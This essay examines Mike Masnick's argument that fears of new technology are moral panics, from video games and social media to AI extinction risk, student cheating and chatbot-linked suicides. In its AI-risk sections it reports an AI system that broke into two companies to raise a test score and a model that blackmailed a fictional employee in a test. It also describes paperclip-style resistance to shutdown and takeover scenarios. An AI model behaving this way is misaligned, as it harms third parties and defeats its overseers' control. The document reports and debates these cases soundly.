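# Mike Masnick's moral panic argument about fears of artificial intelligence

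## What Masnick means by a moral panic

Mike Masnick is an American writer on technology, law and business who founded the website Techdirt and still edits it. He has collected examples of people becoming alarmed by new things, from the printing press to chess, and calls these episodes moral panics. A moral panic is a wave of public alarm in which people treat a thing or a group as a threat to society out of proportion to the evidence. Masnick argues that past alarms over technology were mostly unfounded and that the latest one resembles them, so it deserves doubt. He has used this argument, called the panic argument here, against critics of video games and social media, and he and Techdirt's guest writers now also use it against fears of artificial intelligence. He has never written it up as a formal theory. Readers have to piece it together from blog posts written years apart and check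 who wrote each one, because Techdirt also files other people's posts under its "moral panic" tag.

Techdirt began in 1997 as Masnick's own project. According to the site's description of itself, it grew into a group blog about how policy, technology and law affect companies' ability to innovate, and later began covering civil liberties and consumer rights. His company, Floor64, runs both the site and the Copia Institute, a Silicon Valley think tank he also founded. Columbia World Projects' short biography, *Mike Masnick*, mentions his coverage of the SOPA copyright bill and his coining of "Streisand effect" for the way attempts to suppress speech draw attention to it.

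Techdirt asks its readers for support and runs a shop, and its description of itself names no outside funders for the site or the institute. In August 2024 Masnick joined the board of the social media company Bluesky, his first outside corporate board. In Techdirt's *Why I'm Joining The Bluesky Board* he promised to be open about the seat in stories about Bluesky or other decentralised platforms, and to hand stories to colleagues if his roles conflicted. He does not mention the seat in two 2026 posts opposing limits on teenagers' use of social media, though any social media company has a stake in that subject. The seat probably explains little about his views, since he was writing about moral panics at least thirteen years before he joined. He also uses AI regularly and is happy with it. In August 2026 he wrote on Techdirt that he runs his drafts through an editing tool he built himself,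 usually using Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and that one part of it is there only to find weaknesses in his arguments. He still writes the articles himself, and thinks AI does that badly.

### The sociologists' definition

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in English seaside towns. The first big incident, at Clacton over Easter 1964, consisted of some scuffles, broken windows and damaged beach huts, but national newspapers reported a day of terror. Cohen traced how the press, the police, magistrates and politicians increased one another's alarm until the youths became "folk devils", visible symbols of whatever was going wrong with the country. In his introduction to the 2002 third edition, he wrote that calling something a moral panic does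 not imply that the thing is imaginary.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in *Moral Panics* (1994). They named five criteria, and Cohen's case illustrates each:

- Concern: people worry more than they did, and polls, press coverage or proposed laws register it. After Clacton, members of Parliament called for harsher penalties.
- Hostility: people come to see some group as the enemy. Newspapers and magistrates cast the mods and rockers in that role.
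- Consensus: a substantial part of society, though perhaps not a majority, agrees that the threat is real. In 1964 the press, the police and the courts largely did.
- Disproportionality: the alarm exceeds the measurable threat. The damage at Clacton came to a few hundred pounds.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up and dies down quickly. Within a few years the mods and rockers had dropped out of the news.

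Disproportionality is the most important of the five criteria, because the other four would also fit many justified campaigns, such as the one against drunk driving. It is also the hardest to establish, because showing that the alarm exceeds the threat requires knowing how large the threat is.

A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology or medium. The media scholar Alice Marwick used the word in 2008 to describe fears of sexual predators on the social network MySpace. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation of technology, then did the most to spread it, mainly through a long 2013 article on what he called threat inflation. He thought exaggerated fears lead to precautionary laws that block useful inventions before anyone has tried them. Masnick shares that worry and uses the same word.

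### Masnick's version

Masnick's clearest short account of a moral panic is a 2011 Techdirt post, *The Inevitability Of Techno Moral Panics*. In the pattern it describes, a new technology appears and people predict harm, nearly always to women and children first. His example, taken from a *Wall Street Journal* article, is the electrification of homes, when people feared that lit windows would show predators when women and children were home. Masnick describes himself as sceptical of panics that "almost never seem to have any evidence to back them up". When somebody points out the resemblance to earlier scares, the new generation replies that "this is different", and Masnick answers that it almost never is. Later the fear looks foolish, which makes his examples funny.

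There are plenty of them. A fifteenth-century writer held that anyone who gave up copying by hand because of printing was "no true lover of the Scriptures". Nineteenth-century travellers heard that trains going faster than 20 miles an hour would asphyxiate them. A century ago critics asked whether the telephone made men lazy and broke up home life. Someone once condemned chess as an inferior amusement that robs the mind of time and does nothing for the body. Techdirt's *Another 19th Century Moral Panic* adds the theatre, the waltz and Thomas Edison's phonograph, which *The New York Times* in 1878 expected to destroy all confidence between people. (Whether these stories are accurate, and whether they are a fair sample, is a separate matter.)

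Masnick writes "almost" in the 2011 post, so his claim is about frequency and a few real dangers would not refute it. He offers no count, however.

His version also differs from the sociologists'. Hostility and consensus hardly figure in it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require disproportion to be established in each case before the label applies, but Masnick only sometimes looks at the evidence before calling an alarm a panic. At other times he recognises the familiar features (children in danger, a claim that this time is different) and takes them as grounds for expecting the evidence to be missing. The first approach is an ordinary empirical argument, while the second, the panic argument proper, depends entirely on past cases. A reader of the theatre post objected to the second use, complaining that the label lets Techdirt's writers dismiss anyone who disagrees with them, because there is always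 another past panic to use as a comparison.

The anthropologist Genevieve Bell, whose research the *Journal* article described, proposed three conditions for predicting whether a technology will cause a panic. It has to change people's relationship to time, to space and to other people. Masnick doubted that this always holds, since video games, comic books and chess all set off panics without obviously doing all three. One of his readers objected that the conditions also fit air travel, refrigerators, restaurants and yoga classes. Both objections seem right, so the conditions do not sort technologies very well.

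### Video games

The video game scare is probably the best evidence for Masnick's pattern. Techdirt's *The Glorious History Of Video Game Panics*, apparently by the regular contributor Timothy Geigner and not by Masnick, retells its history from an article in the magazine *Reason*. It begins with pinball arcades, where young people and working-class immigrants gathered and girls were rumoured to be kidnapped into prostitution. New York banned pinball until 1976, and Masnick has written that this was partly because people thought it corrupted the young. People later feared that the arcade game *Death Race* would teach children to run people over, and critics blamed *Doom* for the Columbine school shooting. The prediction about running people over returned with *Grand Theft Auto*, though it had not come true the first time.

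Geigner offers an explanation, missing from Masnick's 2011 post, of why moral panics fade. He suggests that a panic lasts about a generation because the children who enjoyed the new thing grow up, know from experience that it did them no harm, and find something else to worry about. That is much longer than Goode and Ben-Yehuda had in mind when they called panics volatile. An alarm could also fade because people got used to a harm, which would look much the same to an observer.

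For video games, though, the US Supreme Court has provided something close to an independent measure of whether the fear was disproportionate. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it considered the research when it struck down a California law against selling or renting violent games to minors. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link to harm. Every court that had considered the state's studies had rejected them. At best, the studies showed a correlation between playing and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes afterwards, and these effects looked much like those of other violent media.

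### Social media

The evidence on social media is messier. Masnick's main opponent is Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames smartphones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. In the spring of 2026, Haidt published an essay giving seven lines of evidence for his view. Masnick replied in April with *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright*, a Techdirt article built around a new Pew Research Center survey.

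That survey, reported in *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026), asked teenagers themselves. On each platform, Masnick reports, about six in ten users said that what they saw there made no difference to how they felt about themselves, and about a quarter said it made them feel better and worse equally. Among the rest, more said it made them feel better than worse, by 15% to 3% on TikTok, 13% to 2% on Snapchat and 10% to 3% on Instagram. About seven in ten users called their experience mostly positive, and 3% called it mostly negative. But 44% of parents thought their teenager spent too much time on TikTok, while only 28% of the teenagers who used it thought they did. Masnick sees that gap as summing up the moral panic.

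Masnick accepts that a small minority of teenagers cannot handle social media well. He also says people should take seriously that around 40% of TikTok users said it hurt their sleep, though he adds that writers in the nineteenth century were already blaming reading in bed for lost sleep. He argues that social media is mostly not the cause of young people's struggles, and that those who are already struggling and getting too little help spend more time online. He concludes that they need counsellors and therapy, and that a ban for everyone would leave them no better off.

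The Pew numbers are evidence against the claim that social media makes the typical teenager miserable, but weaker evidence against harm to a minority. Masnick calls 3% barely distinguishable from a rounding error, but with roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, most of them on TikTok, it is several hundred thousand people. Teenagers' own reports also can't settle which way the causation runs. On that question, Masnick's reply to Haidt doesn't discuss the two lines of evidence a reader would most want him to address, Haidt's fifth and sixth. He says he disagrees with people who think those lines answer the point about reversed causation, but declines to explain why because it would take him too far off topic.

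The best evidence for Haidt's side comes from studies that can separate cause from effect. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the different dates at which Facebook reached American colleges to measure its effect, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. These were college students using an early Facebook, so the result may not apply to a fourteen-year-old on TikTok. Teenagers are also more negative about social media when asked about its effect on their peers. In an earlier Pew survey, 48% said it had a negative effect on people their age, up from 32% in 2022, as The Up and Up's *Teens vs. Social Media* reported. Roughly one in five said it hurt their own mental health in Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (2025). The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, in *New data*, concluded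 that teenagers think social media is bad, just not for them. Masnick could answer that they have absorbed the adults' panic, but it is just as possible that people notice harm in their friends more readily than in themselves.

Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026), in *A 'Goldilocks' Effect for Online Teens*, described a very large study of pupils from fourth to twelfth grade in which moderate users fared better than both heavy users and abstainers. This complicates the case for a ban and, almost as much, the claim that heavy use is nothing to worry about.

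### The Ohio ruling

In June 2026, two months after the Pew post, a federal appeals court decided a case that depended partly on the same question. A 2023 Ohio law requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before they contract with a child under 16, and to deny the child access without it. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, sued, and a district court blocked the law. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Judge Eric Clay's lead opinion applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law that restricts speech, which few laws survive. The test requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and Clay held that the Ohio law did.

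In his response, Techdirt's *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling*, Masnick applies the label to an opponent who has evidence. He writes that the opening pages of Clay's opinion are nothing but "cherry-picked, out-of-context horror stories", with no mention of the evidence on the other side. This is an overstatement, because Clay grants early on that much of the available evidence shows only correlation and that social media may benefit some children, though he gives these points little space and adds that some experiments suggest a causal effect. Masnick also says that the opinion treats the US Surgeon General's 2023 report as proof of causation when, according to the report itself, there is none. Clay, however, writes only of "a potentially significant connection" between social media and harms such as depression.

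Masnick's argument about the standard of proof is stronger. In *Brown*, California lost partly because it could not show that violent games cause harm. Clay said Ohio's case was different because its evidence was stronger and its law does not single out any ideas. He found it enough that the link to children's wellbeing seemed "neither novel nor implausible". Many of the fears in Masnick's collection would have passed that test in their day. AEI's *Flawed appellate decision upholding an online parental consent mandate merits reversal* quotes Masnick and makes a similar complaint, calling Clay's reading of the evidence "exceedingly deferential".

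Masnick blames "the majority" for all this, but the reasoning about evidence is Clay's alone. Judge Alice Batchelder agreed only with the result. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented, and Masnick praises him at length. Ritz argued that minors have free speech rights, that a company cannot know whether the person giving consent is really the parent, and that a single act of consent does nothing to supervise a child afterwards. Yet Ritz also wrote that he did not doubt "that unfettered social media access can and does harm minors". He reached the conclusion Masnick likes best while accepting the premise Masnick calls a panic. The legal case against Ohio does not need the history of false alarms, because a person can believe the danger is real and still think the law is unconstitutional.

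The law was still on hold in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026). In October, NetChoice previewed the petition it plans to bring to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

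## The argument against claims of AI catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Many signatories worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Masnick responded on 11 April with *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*, published on Techdirt.

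The title of Masnick's post is only half sarcastic. Silicon Valley used to "move fast and break things", and he thinks it is an improvement that people who build AI now consider what could go wrong. But he also complains that talk of doom distracts from harm AI is already doing, relies on stale scenarios, helps companies sell their products, and will lead to rules that leave AI to a few of them. These are mostly claims about evidence and motive. Masnick never uses the words "moral panic" in the post, and he draws on history mainly through a comparison with an earlier fight over privacy. Most of the post could therefore be right even if the moral panic argument had no merit.

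### Present harms

Masnick's main example of a present harm is software that lengthens criminal sentences on the basis of unknown inputs. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to a sentence for which the judge had consulted a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept the formula secret. Masnick writes that none of the "doom and gloomers" seem very interested in problems like this. He quotes Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models, who replied to the open letter that attention should go to exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power.

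This is a little unfair to the signatories, who also asked for watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. Gebru's group said it agreed with some of their recommendations.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, covered its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. People also worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

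That is good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both worries at once. It doesn't quite answer Masnick, whose complaint was about people with influence. An experiment with headlines can't show how legislators divide their limited time or how foundations divide their limited money. That would take a study of bills, budgets and newspaper space.

The two camps may also now want similar things. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security specialists think the AI incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Many people who fear extinction are asking for tighter oversight too.

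### Paperclips and runaway research

Masnick says that the scenarios all seem to come from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he thinks has no relevance to the real world. In Bostrom's story, someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI bears people no ill will, but they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. So it gets rid of them and turns the planet into paperclips. Bostrom meant the story to illustrate two points rather than to forecast events: a system can be very intelligent without sharing any human values, and almost any goal gives such a system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off.

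Masnick is right that a story is not evidence, but the people who expect catastrophe now make a different argument. AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. If that work becomes fully automatic, each generation of systems could build the next, faster than people can follow. Nobody has a reliable method of alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what its developers intend. Training rewards good behaviour, but a system might behave well in training for the wrong reasons. If it were much more capable than people and had the wrong goals, it could take control and keep it.

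In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning of systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them (Fortune, 2026). One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the process to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board in September, expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He wrote that most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

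Every step of this is open to dispute. Automated research might run short of computing power or be held up by slow experiments, and alignment might turn out to be easier than Christiano fears. Masnick objects that the scenarios seem "static" and that their authors admit they don't know exactly how things will go wrong. A common reply is that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result. That prediction is justified in chess because thousands of recorded games show how much better grandmasters are, but there is no such record of AI playing against humanity.

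However, Axios reported that by late July 2026 an AI system, acting on its own, had broken into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. This is a small-scale example of Bostrom's mechanism, in which a system pursues a harmless goal by means nobody wanted. The break-ins were far less serious than extinction, but they make it hard to argue that the paperclip story has no bearing on the real world.

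Probability estimates are the weakest part of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whom Masnick quotes against the open letter, and Sayash Kapoor have since argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Axios explained that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory. Someone that uncertain can't call the risk negligible either, but a government considering an expensive restriction needs more evidence than such an estimate provides.

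### Fear as marketing

Masnick suspected AI companies of telling the public to be scared while selling the solution. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the same charge at greater length that week, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. Her main example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". She argues that such talk makes OpenAI's products look enormously powerful to investors and future employees.

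Masnick still held this view in July 2026, when he wrote on Techdirt that Anthropic often seems to treat "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy. He added that even if there is "some truth" to the company's warnings, they are very convenient for it. In saying so, he more or less concedes that Anthropic's motive can't settle whether its warnings are true.

Marketing doesn't explain very well who is worried, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person warning of human extinction from AI, founded his research institute in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI existed. The pause that the open letter's signatories wanted would have stopped OpenAI's most valuable work, although one of them, Elon Musk, had incorporated his own AI company that same month and stood to benefit from a delay for OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training,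 which would be an expensive step to take for publicity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could end humanity. He left before his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, as he told Axios, according to Gizmodo. He did gain a great deal of attention, including a Wikipedia article the next day.

### Who gets to build AI

Masnick's last complaint is about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to serve their own interests, often by shutting out rivals. He compares the situation to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. After the scandal broke in 2018, people demanded that Facebook protect their data better. In Masnick's view, this gave Facebook more control, when users should have been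 given control instead. He expected fear of AI to similarly put the technology in the hands of a few "trustworthy" companies that would keep out the "riff raff".

Five weeks later, Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful AI systems, which was very close to what Masnick had predicted. The laws that followed fit his prediction less well.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, but Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection is nearly the reverse of Masnick's. A milder bill, SB 53, became law in September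 2025. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it, and Anthropic endorsed it.

Opposing a law that largely exempts startups would fit with the big companies wanting one that keeps out startups, but they opposed SB 1047 as well. Anthropic's support looks more like what Masnick has in mind, yet the rules it supported burden Anthropic itself. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes the opposite complaint about Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that if his warnings are right, he should be pushing for much stronger rules than SB 53, which it calls relatively light-touch.

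Events in 2026 fit Masnick's argument better. By July the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published proposals for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that those companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. Amodei rejected the charge of capture in August. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies, and that everything depends on what a regulation contains. His second point is surely right, so each rule has to be checked for capture separately.

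A limit on computation that covers only the largest firms today will cover much smaller ones as computing gets cheaper. Weiss-Blatt's *2024*, a Techdirt review of that year's "AI panic", notes that the Future of Life Institute wanted strict regulation of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a limit that the institute said would cover fewer than ten systems. By the end of 2025, she wrote, tens of models had passed it. A revenue limit, like California's, mostly avoids this problem.

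Senior Trump administration officials have also supported the capture argument. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Masnick is not their ally, and in his July 2026 post he attacks the same administration for considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

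That post also contains his most precise version of the argument. Amodei had opposed banning open-weight models, and he called harmless ones "a public good" in his statement for Anthropic. But he wanted every sufficiently capable model, including Anthropic's, to pass safety tests before release. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Masnick replies that testing would catch a dangerous capability however the model acquired it, so the crackdown would only hurt cheaper competitors without improving safety. This seems correct as a point about product safety, but Amodei's stated reason for the crackdown was that distillation lets Chinese companies with too few chips come within months of the American frontier, which testing would not prevent.

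Masnick calls safety testing "obviously important", but he fears that a legal mandate would turn it into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He adds that vetting technologies in advance has historically tended not to work well. Like his panic argument, this claim appeals to past cases, but he gives no examples and doesn't discuss drugs, airliners or nuclear reactors, all of which regulators vet in advance.

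The Facebook comparison also fails here because people who manage their own data badly mostly hurt themselves, while someone who uses an open model to make a dangerous virus hurts strangers. Masnick thinks openness helps defenders, as it has with open-source software, where flaws get fixed faster because more people are looking for them. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to help attackers. Neither has much evidence specific to AI, but unlike with ordinary software, nobody can recall a model from the people who have already downloaded it.

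### Where Weiss-Blatt goes further

Masnick allows that the people he criticises may have a point, but Weiss-Blatt hardly concedes this. She uses the dismissive label "AI doomer" for people who think advanced AI may well cause catastrophe, and compares them to doomsday cultists. She writes that Altman at least has products to sell, while Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris sell the panic itself, which she calls "Panic-as-a-Business".

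Her test for spotting a doomer has seven parts. Doomers make up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, have no evidence for them, have seen or read too much science fiction, and want AI stopped because of its godlike power. They also believe that only they and a chosen few can stop it, want money for doing so, and ignore trade-offs. The last part comes from Adam Thierer, the analyst who popularised the term "technopanic". She judges that Harris and Yudkowsky meet all seven and that the AI critic Gary Marcus does not. The first two parts assume what she needs to show. If doomers have no evidence by definition, the label can't be used to judge whether a particular person's fears are justified.

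In her review of 2024, she also estimates funding for work on existential risk at $1.6 billion, most of it from a few billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. This funding explains how the cause became so well organised, but it has little bearing on whether the fears are correct.

Her best evidence is a set of old proposals. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, once suggested banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations. That would have covered Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and people have since used freely without catastrophe. This precedent is more useful for judging fears of AI than chess or electric light. The proposed limit was a precaution rather than a prediction, but the protest group Stop AI once warned of doom from any model above the same limit, and later dropped the claim.

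Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, criticizes a documentary about AI in which an interviewee says that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail a fictional employee. She objects that the researchers pressed the model hard and tried hundreds of prompts before getting this result. Viewers needed to know that, but the researchers did not tell the model to blackmail anyone. Tests like this can show what a system will do in bad circumstances, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen. Weiss-Blatt also rejects the film's claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI, because consumer protection, civil rights and many other laws already apply to AI. These laws do apply, but most of them govern what a product does to people and put few limits on what a laboratory may build.

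Weiss-Blatt also links predictions of AI catastrophe to violence, which Masnick's 2023 post does not. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and she says he was advocating violence. He was describing how states might enforce an international ban, which is an extreme proposal but different from urging private citizens to attack anyone. In December 2025 she wrote about a co-founder of Stop AI who had renounced nonviolence and, according to the group, assaulted another member. The group expelled him and warned the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Her worry about where such rhetoric can lead is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the predictions are false.

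### September 2026

Weiss-Blatt wrote in her 2024 review that AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down". A reader replied that, if anything, it was higher than before. For a while she seemed right, and as late as March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy said that people had stopped talking about the end of the world. Then Coxon resigned, a colleague still at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and extinction returned to the headlines.

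Masnick himself seems not to have written about the episode, but Karl Bode, a longtime Techdirt writer, attacked it on his own site. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the prediction of mass extinction completely unsubstantiated and says the people making it lack the experience and credentials to make it. The second criticism is fair to Coxon, who was 27 and had spent four months at Anthropic, but not to Christiano. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, makes a better complaint about Coxon, that he doesn't explain what anyone should do about the danger.

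Bode mainly argues that there is no evidence that software is about to gain "full human awareness" and destroy humanity. The case for catastrophe doesn't depend on awareness, however. Bostrom's paperclip machine need not be conscious, and Christiano's fear is about control. Bode also grants more than his title suggests. He thinks bad actors could use AI to develop new bioweapons or take down an energy grid, and that automated hacking has taken a frightening turn. He doesn't think the software is the real problem. He instead blames the people who own and use it, and regulators who, he says, no longer function. If he is right about the regulators, they can't be relied on to stop someone from using AI to develop a bioweapon.

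## The argument against claims of everyday AI harm

Techdirt also disputes more ordinary fears about AI: that students will cheat with it, that chatbots drive people to suicide, and that fake text and video will fool the public. Any such harms should have left evidence by now, so Techdirt's scepticism about them is easier to check than its scepticism about extinction.

### Cheating at school

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, teachers began to fear that students would have it do their homework. Masnick replied in December 2023 with Techdirt's *ChatGPT Cheating Fears Seem Overstated*, which places the worry among the "overblown fears and moral panics" about generative AI. He cited anonymous surveys of students at more than 40 US high schools by Challenge Success, a school reform nonprofit co-founded by Denise Pope of Stanford. Between 60% and 70% of students admitted to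 cheating, about the same as before ChatGPT. Masnick also cited a Pew survey in which 69% of teenagers thought it acceptable to use ChatGPT to research new topics, but only 20% thought it acceptable to use it to write essays.

Pope's group asked whether students had done any of several dishonest things in the previous month, so the cheating figure measures how many students cheated but not how much. A boy who copied one maths answer in 2022 and had ChatGPT write all his essays in 2023 would count as one cheater both times. When two thirds of students already cheat in some way, a new method could make cheating far more frequent and hardly change the number of cheaters. Masnick partly concedes this, granting that the nature of the cheating could be very different even if the number of cheaters held steady. He then turns to what students consider acceptable, but their views are a poor guide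 to their behaviour, since most of them admit to cheating.

Students may also not think of what they do as cheating. A college professor commented under the post that he had caught a student copying homework from the instructor's manual, errors included, and that the student swore this was not cheating. Another reader, a former teaching assistant, wrote that when a professor put a wrong answer online as a trap, well over 30% of the class handed it in. He added that students like these went on to fail their exams because they had never practised the basic problems.

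Masnick also thought ChatGPT's writing was "average" at best and that teachers would usually notice it. Peter Scarfe and colleagues tested this at the University of Reading in *A Real-World Test of Artificial Intelligence Infiltration of a University Examinations System* (2024). They submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 for 33 invented psychology students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, missed 94% of the AI answers and on average gave them better grades than real students got. GPT-4 was already on sale when Masnick wrote his post, and current models are much better.

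Students now use AI much more, too. Pew found that 13% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. Its *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that by the autumn of 2025 just over half had used some chatbot for schoolwork, and about one in ten did all or most of it with a chatbot's help. Much of this use is legitimate, but the last group can't be learning in the way their teachers intended.

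Whether AI harms learning seems to depend on how students use it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, which improved their practice scores by 48%. On a later exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

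A Stanford review, described by *Education Week* in November 2026 in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. The reviewers examined 1,686 papers and found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

This is fairly favorable to Masnick's practical advice. He liked an assignment in which students correct an essay written by ChatGPT, and he preferred teaching with the tool to banning it. He was probably also right that ChatGPT did not turn large numbers of honest students into cheats in its first year. But a student can learn less without adding to the number of cheaters, so the surveys he used could not settle whether ChatGPT harms learning, which is the more important part of the fear.

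### Chatbots and suicide

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative who had confided in a chatbot died by suicide. In February 2026, Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, apparently written by Masnick, argued that nobody understands suicide well enough to say that a chatbot caused one. The post opens with his usual argument that people who need something to blame once picked cyberbullying, then social media, then Amazon, and now pick AI.

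Most of the post, however, is about psychiatry and doesn't depend on that history. It draws on a *New York Times* article about Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist who lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years. None had told him they intended to harm themselves. One literature review found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. Galynker wants doctors to look instead for a state of "frantic hopelessness", which can come on suddenly. Masnick reasons that if specialists can't predict the suicide of a patient they are treating, outsiders should not be confident that a chatbot caused one. They would have to know that the hopelessness would have gone away without the chatbot, and he says there is no evidence for that. He concedes that a chatbot can make things worse for someone already in crisis, for example by "validating"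 their sense of helplessness.

This argument mixes up predicting a death with explaining it afterwards. A doctor can't predict which of her patients will crash a car next year, but an investigator can often establish that the brakes failed. The chatbot would also have mattered if, without it, the person had still felt hopeless but had told a parent or lived through the worst night.

The figure about denied intent also counts against the companies. Psychiatrists can be excused because their patients hid the danger from them, but people often don't hide it from a chatbot. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A company whose product receives such messages gets a warning that Galynker did not.

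The best reply to Masnick came from one of his readers, who commented that we can't really know whether an AI caused a suicide, but we can know whether its maker took reasonable steps to avoid one. Negligence law works in roughly this way. A court asks whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness contributed to the harm. In California, where many families are suing OpenAI, the carelessness has to be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only cause. Masnick concedes that chatbots can make a crisis worse, which is a good part of what these families need to prove. They still have to show that the contribution was substantial in a particular case, and his doubts about that are reasonable. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide.

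No jury decided that question in the best-known early case. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had been struggling with his mental health and having sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and allowed 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Masnick says companies settle such cases to keep their names out of headlines about suicide. That is plausible,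 so the settlement proves little either way.

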